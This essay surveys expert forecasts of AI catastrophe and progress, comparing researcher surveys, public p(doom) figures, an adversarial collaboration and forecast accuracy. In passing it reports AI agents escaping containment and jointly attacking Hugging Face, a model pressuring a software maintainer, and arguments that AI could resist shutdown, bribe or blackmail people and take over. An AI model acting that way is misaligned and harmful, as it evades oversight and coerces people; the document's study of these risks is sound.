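AI Impacts' two surveys of AI researchers can be compared directly because it asked nearly the same questions and chose participants in the same way both times. The tournament and LEAP used the same definition of AI catastrophe, so their figures for it are comparable too. The tournament's experts put the probability at 12 percent, higher than LEAP's experts did even for a world of rapid progress. But the two groups had different members, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

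The AGI dates refer to different milestones, but the 17-year gap between the safety leaders and the LEAP experts probably comes more from who was asked than from the definitions. The safety leaders had to account for robots, and several of them said this pushed their dates later. LEAP excluded physical work, which should have made its milestone easier to reach, but it also required high performance in every occupation and agreement from a majority of the panel.

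None of the figures directly estimates the probability of an AI takeover. A takeover that left most people alive would not count as a catastrophe in the tournament or in LEAP. It would count as disempowerment in the questions put to the AI researchers and the safety leaders, but a dictatorship run by people with the help of AI might also count.

### Who is invited and who replies

For its 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The response rate in 2023 was 15 percent. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

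AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that selection bias explains its results. Its invitation describes the subject as the future of AI progress and doesn't mention risk, and AI Impacts pays respondents about $50 so that people with no special interest will take part. Around 95 percent of the people who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit over a question about extinction. The strongest evidence is that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment. Only about 10 percent of respondents said the subject particularly interested them, too few to have produced that median.

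This answers the charge that worried activists created the result, but it doesn't rule out a subtler bias from the 90 percent who didn't reply in 2024. Suppose nonrespondents were only half as likely as respondents to give a 10 percent chance or more. The share giving such an estimate would then fall from 51 percent of respondents to about 28 percent of all invited researchers, and the median would drop below 10 percent. That 28 percent would still see a risk that most industries would consider intolerable.

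AI Impacts finds people to survey through their publications, and the leading AI companies now publish less, so it probably reaches too few of the researchers who work with the strongest models. The newest results in its series were also well over a year old when they appeared, which matters because AI is advancing quickly. METR's time horizon for the best models grew more than twentyfold between December 2024 and spring 2026.

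In summer 2024, University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, more than AI Impacts did, as described in Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Only 3 percent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern, according to Portfolio. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person can think disaster 10 percent likely and still worry more about misinformation. AI Impacts adds that the London survey had a response rate of 4 percent and that its organisers apparently discarded a fifth of the completed answers.

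How respondents are selected can greatly affect a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience answered a slightly differently worded question and had seen two more years of AI progress, but neither is likely to explain a tenfold difference.

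### What prominent people say

Individual estimates, often called p(doom), get more attention than any survey. Axios lists several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99 percent, and Elon Musk has said about 20 percent. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 10 and 25 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said 10 to 20 percent, while calling any such number a wild guess based on gut feeling. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, also calls all the guesses wild, but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

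More people gave figures in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that its staff sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which brings the deadline forward by about six years. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, as quoted in Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

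Later that month the nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 percent or more, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges it found people through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. The interviews show that some insiders are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

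A few prominent people have kept to the same date for AGI for years. At the end of 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote that he expected human-level AI around 2028, and in 2023 he still gave even odds of it by then. Researchers in AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, gave a date more than thirty years later than his.

Many probabilities have no deadline, which makes them hard to compare even when the same person gives them. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, didn't seem unreasonable. If the risk stayed at 10 percent per decade until 2100, the total would be about 54 percent, far above the 10 to 20 percent he had given before. The two estimates are compatible only if he expects most of the danger in the next ten years, or if he has become much more worried.

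## Why do informed people disagree?

Informed people disagree less about how capable AI will become than about what would happen next. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked worried experts and sceptical forecasters to debate the risk for eight weeks. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically useful cognitive work this century, yet their estimates of the chance of catastrophe still differed more than a hundredfold. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses public estimates that range from 0 percent (Yann LeCun) to almost 100 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky).

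### Takeover as the expected result

Yudkowsky and Soares make the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the title literally, for any superintelligence built with roughly today's methods and understanding. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system behaves well, but it doesn't let anyone choose what the system ends up wanting. Their main comparison is with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sweet food because sweetness signalled energy, yet whose descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy. An AI that learned to be helpful in training could likewise come to prefer something that only resembles helpfulness, and people might not notice until it had the power to get what it preferred.

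Yudkowsky and Soares argue that few of the preferences a superintelligence might have would be best served by leaving people alive and in charge. They also argue that people would get only one attempt at controlling it, because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. In their view, experience with weaker systems doesn't solve this, because no test can reproduce a situation in which an AI could really win. They don't claim to know how it would win, but they expect it to, just as a beginner playing the best chess program can't predict its moves but can predict the result. They therefore want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

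The comparison with evolution is a good reason to expect surprises from AI, but a weaker reason to expect fatal ones. Evolution involved no deliberate inspection or correction, whereas developers can examine a model, retrain it and try again, however imperfectly. The comparison with chess assumes that both sides start level, but people would start with nearly all the resources, including the power supply. The case therefore depends heavily on the claim that there is only one attempt. That claim is strong if AI passes quickly from too weak to matter to too strong to stop, but much weaker if the change takes years.

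### A serious risk that people can reduce

Bengio accepts much of this reasoning but is less confident about the outcome. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that the danger comes from combining great intelligence with the ability to pursue goals in the world, and that developers could build the intelligence alone. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities but have no goals of its own. It could also guard other systems by estimating the chance that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

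Bengio argues that even a small chance of an irreversible disaster justifies serious precautions, and that nobody can rule such a disaster out. This position is hard to refute, but it doesn't settle how much people should give up to reduce the risk. A 1 percent risk might justify strict testing, whereas a 90 percent risk would justify a halt. His technical proposal also has a commercial problem, because AI companies are racing to sell agents. A company that refused to build them would probably lose customers unless the law bound its competitors too.

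### Transformative, but at the speed of institutions

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. Prospect contrasted it with Kokotajlo's warnings and called it important, though much less hyped. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean trivial. They distinguish inventing better methods from making products, adopting those products and reorganising work around them. The later stages are slow. Factory owners took about four decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their factories instead of just replacing the steam engine.

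Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. People can use AI too, so a future AI system would compete with teams of people using AI tools, not with unaided individuals. They predicted that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. For safety, they would rely less on perfecting an AI's goals than on restricting its access, monitoring it and cutting it off when something goes wrong, as engineers do with other unreliable components.

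In their November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the three authors call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence, and they still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. They consider making society more resilient the most neglected defence.

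Slow adoption protects some places better than others. A hospital may take ten years to change how it works, but AI companies use their own newest models, often before anyone else does. The delay is therefore shortest where a rogue deployment would be most dangerous. The agents' attack on Hugging Face didn't depend on an industry reorganising itself first. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had left its agents a way to communicate and reach the internet, and that tighter restrictions would have stopped them. The details of the attack largely support this reply, but such restrictions only help if companies apply them under competitive pressure.

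### Do today's methods lack something essential?

LeCun doubts that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that intelligence needs an internal model of the physical world, learned largely from sensory experience, that a system can use to plan. He also argues that errors accumulate when a model works one step at a time. If each step has an independent 1 percent chance of a mistake that ruins the answer, the model will get through 500 steps without one only about 0.7 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks generalise poorly beyond cases that resemble their training data, and that they need to be combined with symbolic systems, which follow explicit logical rules.

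On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had developed the proof with an internal version of Claude. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), independent experts certified it the next day. Alpöge chose a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

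This result contradicts the simple version of LeCun's error argument, because errors don't have to accumulate when a program can identify the faulty steps and the model can try again. It fits Marcus's view better, because Lean is a symbolic system, so the success came from combining symbolic systems with neural networks, as he recommends. His doubts about generalisation look weaker, however. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, 2026) that an earlier AI proof of a related result had used many familiar ideas, but that the Riemann proof seemed at first glance to be completely different.

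Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* offers two readings of the result. AI may be close to superintelligence, or its abilities may not extend far beyond abstract fields, so that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The poor results on METR's open-ended tasks favour the second reading for now. LeCun's point about the physical world also stands, since proving a theorem doesn't require seeing or handling objects.

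However, this objection is mainly about timing. If present methods lack something, a researcher may find it, and LeCun's company is trying to. LeCun is also less worried because he thinks the urge to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, not from intelligence. But according to the instrumental convergence argument, an AI without that urge could still seek power as a means to its other goals. LeCun also expects developers to build in objectives that keep AI safe. Bengio and Yudkowsky disagree about whether developers can do this.

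### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether better discussion would bring the two sides together. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. In April and May 2023 the participants read background material, debated online and held calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's view. They defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that left most people alive would not have counted.

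| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
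| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Persuasion had little to do with even the small movement in the estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of those six credited governments' growing attention to AI. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either, because each group could state most of the other's arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out a central point of the concerned group, that survival requires many things to go right.

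The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. The crux expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The concerned group gave this a 25 percent chance and the sceptics 1 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would remove about 5 percent of the disagreement between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic, mainly because the concerned participant would become somewhat less worried if the answer were no. Several popular questions would not have changed the estimate of the typical member of either group, including whether AI raises American economic growth to 4 percent a year and whether the government requires tests before release.

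Most of the disagreement was about the longer term and how the world works in general. The sceptics expected change to be slow and distrusted theories with many steps. The concerned participants reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they couldn't agree on whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something much more intelligent.

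Arithmetic explains part of this result. A person who gives catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance can't coherently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later raising that estimate to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is 0.1 percent. Someone this confident will always report that most near-term questions matter little. The organisers also asked about one event at a time, so they couldn't tell how much several surprises together would have changed people's estimates.

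Two of the surprises now seem to have happened. One question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's list or a Millennium Prize Problem. The sceptics had put the chance at 20 percent and the concerned group at 10. Yet the sceptics had said such a solution would leave their estimate of the chance of catastrophe at about 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's median estimate was slightly lower with a solution (20 percent) than without one (24 percent).

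The other question was whether a developer would disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after the system sought power, which could include hacking autonomously. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which counts if the model cost that much. The sceptics had given such an event a 5 percent chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 0.2 percent. The concerned group had given it a 30 percent chance and said their estimate of catastrophe would then be 30 percent. Taken at face value, these answers mean that even an event this alarming should leave the groups about as far apart as before. But people are poor judges of what will change their minds. Participants spent only about ten minutes on each answer, and concerned participants who had expected new policies to make little difference lowered their estimates when policymakers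 took an interest.

### Capability and consequences

It helps to separate disagreement about how capable AI will become from disagreement about what a given capability would lead to. In a March 2026 study of AI's economic effects, Karger and colleagues divided experts' disagreement in this way and attributed most of it to the consequences. The same can be done roughly for the adversarial collaboration, on the assumption that a catastrophe requires AI that exceeds people in most cognitive fields:

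chance of catastrophe = chance of such AI × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

The sceptics' 0.12 percent is 90 percent times about 0.13 percent, and the concerned group's 20 percent is 88 percent times about 23 percent. Adopting the other side's forecast of capability would hardly change the sceptics' estimate, but adopting its view of the consequences would raise it to about 20 percent.

The division is imprecise, because "consequences" here include later gains in capability. The sceptics thought that AI could surpass people in 95 percent of cognitive fields and still need them for a long tail of important tasks, and that physical skills would take longer still. This partly explains why they expected AI to displace people four centuries later than the concerned group did. Risk estimates also depend more on capability among people who already see a substantial danger. Experts on the Forecasting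 Research Institute's 2026 panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress.

The participants disagreed about what some developments would mean. Ten said a year of global economic growth above 15 percent would make catastrophe more likely, eight said it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI. Others reasoned that if people were getting so much useful work out of AI, they must have kept it under control.

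### Does unfamiliarity explain it?

Perhaps the people who aren't worried haven't encountered the arguments for concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in AI and found that 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and that 33 percent were as unfamiliar with the alignment problem. Those who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned. Answers tended to cluster around two views of AI, as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may not be able to control.

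The clusters overlap more than their labels imply. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. One of the sharpest differences was over whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement was 1.3 among safety researchers and 2.9 among academics.

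Field's results don't show that learning the arguments makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to study them. About 10 percent of those invited took part, and the ten or so safety researchers came mostly from a single fellowship programme. The adversarial collaboration is a better test. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and questioned specialists, but barely changed their minds. The AI Impacts surveys also found the same median estimate among researchers who had thought little about the subject. Unfamiliarity could also be used to explain why safety researchers worry, since those in Field's study knew somewhat less than the others about the technical side of machine learning. Ignorance probably explains why some researchers dismiss the risk without much thought, but it can't explain the disagreement among people who have studied it.

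### Where the recent evidence points

The evidence from 2026 favours the people who expected progress to accelerate once AI does the research. The main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though OpenAI and Google reported much smaller effects. The Riemann proof adds some support. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind it should work for anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. That seems right for parts of the job, such as making a training program run faster, but less convincing for choosing which line of research to pursue. The case for faster progress is now good, but predictions of a rapid leap to superintelligence still rely mostly on theory.

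Recent evidence on how hard alignment is supports both sides. Anthropic improved its older models' conduct by teaching them the reasons for good behaviour, and its newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers replayed the July incident. But hundreds of agents joined an attack that many of them recognised as outside their task, and models now often suspect that they are being tested. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that good behaviour in weak systems proves little about a superintelligence. They may be right, but then bad behaviour in weak systems also proves little. If misconduct in today's models is evidence that alignment is hard, its absence would have to be at least slight evidence against that view.

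Some people expected no warning before a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack in 2026 counts against that view, at least in its simplest form, because it was a clear warning that killed nobody. But a warning helps only if people act on it, and OpenAI restarted its experiments within days of an outage that its agents' messages had caused. The concerned participants in 2023 were unsure what larger warnings would mean. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030 was 37 percent after about ten minutes' thought, but 17 percent after about an hour. The later estimate was lower than their estimate if no such disasters happened. One participant answered 6 percent and another 90. A disaster would show that AI was dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into controlling it.

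The fourth crux is whether capability turns into power. AI gained a great deal of power over computers in 2026, as the results on AISI's simulated network showed, but very little over the physical world. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought that robots would have to improve greatly before AI could threaten everyone, but a concerned participant replied that an AI could bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. Mythos 5 tried to pressure a software maintainer in July and failed, which was a small test of this idea. Another hope is that AI systems with different interests would keep one another in check. The Hugging Face attack gives reason to doubt this, because hundreds of agents cooperated in it. But nearly all of them were copies of one model, and rivals built by different companies might behave differently.

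Society's response is the hardest of these to judge, because people can change it. Sceptics in the collaboration gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop very capable AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, whether by choice, because of the expense or for some other reason. The concerned group gave this a 4 percent chance. Political attention has grown enormously since 2023, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown or supported one. By early December those calls had produced no agreement to slow down. This record gives much more reason to hope that people can notice the danger than that they can coordinate. The lack of agreement is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, whose confidence in institutions assumes that institutions keep up with both AI companies and their customers.

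### Interests and selection

All sides have motives that could distort their judgement. A company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising it, but a company that wants investors and fears lawsuits has reason to play the danger down. These opposing incentives don't show whether a given warning is too strong or too weak. LeCun and Marcus have long promoted alternatives to the methods they criticise. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, so they too have a reputation to protect.

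Selection bias is a larger problem in the safety field. People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it, and those who stay in the field work mostly with people who agree with them. The adversarial collaboration recruited its concerned participants partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project and has long supported work on AI risk. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that safety researchers have a strong temptation to believe they are right, because that would make them among the most important people in history. Superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2 or 3 percent, so the reader took their refusal to do so as a strong sign that the arguments were not good enough.

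Superforecasters, however, earned their reputation in tournaments where the average question stayed open for about seven months. Over that span, it is usually right to expect that nothing dramatic will happen. A habit of expecting this would help them reject most alarming theories, but it would also make them slow to recognise the rare one that was true. Nobody yet knows how accurate they are about events decades away.

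In both groups, the near-term question that participants found most informative was whether their own side would change its mind. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants were using trusted colleagues as a guide to evidence they hadn't seen themselves. The concerned group's question named five alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda, and asked whether at least three would halve their estimates by 2030. Christiano and Nanda both spoke publicly about the danger in September 2026, and neither sounded reassured.

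A source's motives matter most when the public can't check its claims. Anthropic's shares began trading in the same week that Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times, so the company had an obvious interest in good publicity. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can check the proof, so this interest is no reason to doubt it. The company's account of how fast its research is accelerating calls for more care, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, stress the importance of independent evaluation for the same sort of company announcement. The argument that a misaligned AI would resist being switched off is more like the proof, because readers can examine its steps for themselves, whoever gains from their believing it.

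## How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Since 2022, AI's abilities have grown faster than most forecasters expected, especially in mathematics. Forecasters were more accurate about the economy, where AI has so far had little measurable effect, though several company leaders expected AI to change ordinary work sooner than it has. In earlier decades, some forecasters expected progress too early and others too late. This record helps in judging forecasts of capability, but it does little to show who is right about catastrophe. In the largest test so far, the more accurate forecasters were about as worried about catastrophe as the rest.

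### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2 percent chance, another gives it 9 percent, and it happens. The first scores (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96 and the second (0.09 − 1)² = 0.83. Someone who said 50 percent without thinking would have done much better, scoring 0.25. If the event had not happened, the two forecasters would have scored 0.0004 and 0.0081. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their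 best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

One event is weak evidence of whether a forecaster who gave it 2 percent is better than one who gave it 9 percent. Someone who gives 2 percent to each of fifty events should expect one to happen. If exactly one does, that forecaster's average squared error is 0.020, compared with 0.025 for someone who gives each event 9 percent. If five happen, the averages are 0.096 and 0.090, so the 9 percent forecaster does better. The fifty events also have to be reasonably independent. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, they provide an amount of evidence closer to that from one event than from fifty.

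Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, but calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. That person's average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. Another forecaster might say 90 percent on some days and 10 percent on the rest. If it rains on 90 percent of the first group of days and 10 percent of the second, that forecaster is just as well calibrated and scores 0.09.

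For dates, calibration means that about half of the events come before the forecaster's median year and half after it.

### Wrong in both directions

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1985 they were still nowhere near being able to. Simon and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but that took until 1997.

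Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously be better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still hire radiologists. Hinton misjudged the job more than the technology. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also do a lot of other work.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Hinton's prediction as missed, along with three that company leaders made for 2025. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce, and Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90 percent of code. Of the five predictions on the list whose outcome was clear by September 2026, the only one that came true was that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school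 students. The list is short and covers the most publicized predictions, so it is weak evidence of how accurate AI forecasts are in general.

Sceptics have a bad record too. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. AlphaGo did it in 2016. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls the views of his most sceptical computer science colleagues twenty years ago. Even they would have said that the time to panic about an AI takeover was when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved Millennium Prize Problems, the seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000 as the most important unsolved ones in mathematics. All of these things happened in 2026. Aaronson complains that many sceptics have responded by choosing a new test. His complaint seems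 fair, although he is recalling an attitude rather than citing dated forecasts.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the best-known study of old AI predictions in 2012. They found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of these put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. This is suspicious, because a forecaster who says "about twenty years" in every decade isn't using evidence about AI. Twenty years is also convenient for forecasters, because it is near enough to attract interest but far enough away that few people will remember the prediction.

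Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions about AI looked like non-experts', but this result came from misreading a column in a spreadsheet. Katja Grace of AI Impacts found the error in 2016, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. People still cite the result as proof that expertise is worthless in forecasting AI.

More recent surveys don't fit the twenty-year pattern. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), which reports a poll first published in 2014, found that the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 said 2042. The predicted date has not moved later, so the expected wait has become much shorter. Nobody can say yet whether either forecast is right.

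Some researchers' forecasts of narrower achievements can now be checked, and the early ones were very good. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews twelve milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey. The researchers' median dates were too early for six and too late for the other six. One outcome fell outside their 90 percent ranges, because AI had not beaten people at the video game *Angry Birds* by the latest date in the range. That is almost exactly the result expected from well-calibrated forecasters, who would miss about one in twelve such ranges. The researchers also expected AI to be writing high-school history essays by 2023, which few other people did in 2016.

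### The tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a better test because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions, and the criteria for settling them were fixed in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the first scores, from September 2025. By then, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They covered nuclear and biological weapons, energy, carbon capture and AI.

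Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each gave to what AI went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
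| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time. But better language models produced all four results, so anyone who failed to foresee that one development would have done badly on every row.

By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

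The experts expected faster change in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate. This probably helps explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

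Individually, neither experts nor superforecasters beat the simple rules of predicting that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still showed no advantage over extending the trend. This gives some support to forecasters who extrapolate METR's time horizons.

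The institute also tested whether forecasters' accuracy was related to their views on existential risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so neither the worried nor the unworried can cite the tournament as proof that the better forecasters agree with them. But the result doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant to judging the risk, because the participants' accuracy was so similar that a real connection would have been hard to detect, and only some of the 38 questions were about AI.

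More forecasts can be checked in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 percent.

### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the broadest case that forecasters have underestimated AI progress. He compared about 18 months of progress with what various groups had predicted. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders overestimated it slightly. Anyone who heard a leader say that something would happen in six months, and assumed it would take six to 18, would have done pretty well.

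Todd has a stake in the finding that progress beat expectations. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. But he is open about his own errors. He sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, and in two of his five formal forecasts there, the outcome fell outside his range because he had expected much slower progress.

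Reports from the panel and from Epoch AI allow a check on his main figures:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
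| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $105 billion by August 2026 |

The forecasts for FrontierMath are the clearest miss. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that experts forecast a score of 75 percent by 2030, and that only 23 percent of them expected 90 percent or more. AI passed 90 percent more than three years ahead of that date. The public's median forecast for 2030 was 50 percent.

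Todd puts AI's score on LiveCodeBench Pro at 53 percent by the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives 33 percent for GPT-5.2, which a reader of its report points out meant solving five of fifteen problems. If Todd's figure came from a test of the same size, it would mean eight correct answers, so the two scores may differ by only three problems. Both are far above the 14 percent that experts expected for 2026, but so few problems give only a rough measure of progress.

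The time horizon fits Todd's account less well. He writes that most forecasters expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached this in April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panelists gave those forecasts between 20 April and 11 May, and METR published its figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May. That was above the public's median of three hours but slightly below the medians of the experts and superforecasters. Their forecasts of eight months' progress had therefore not yet failed, but they will probably prove too low, because the figure had been 1.5 hours when the survey opened and seven months remained.

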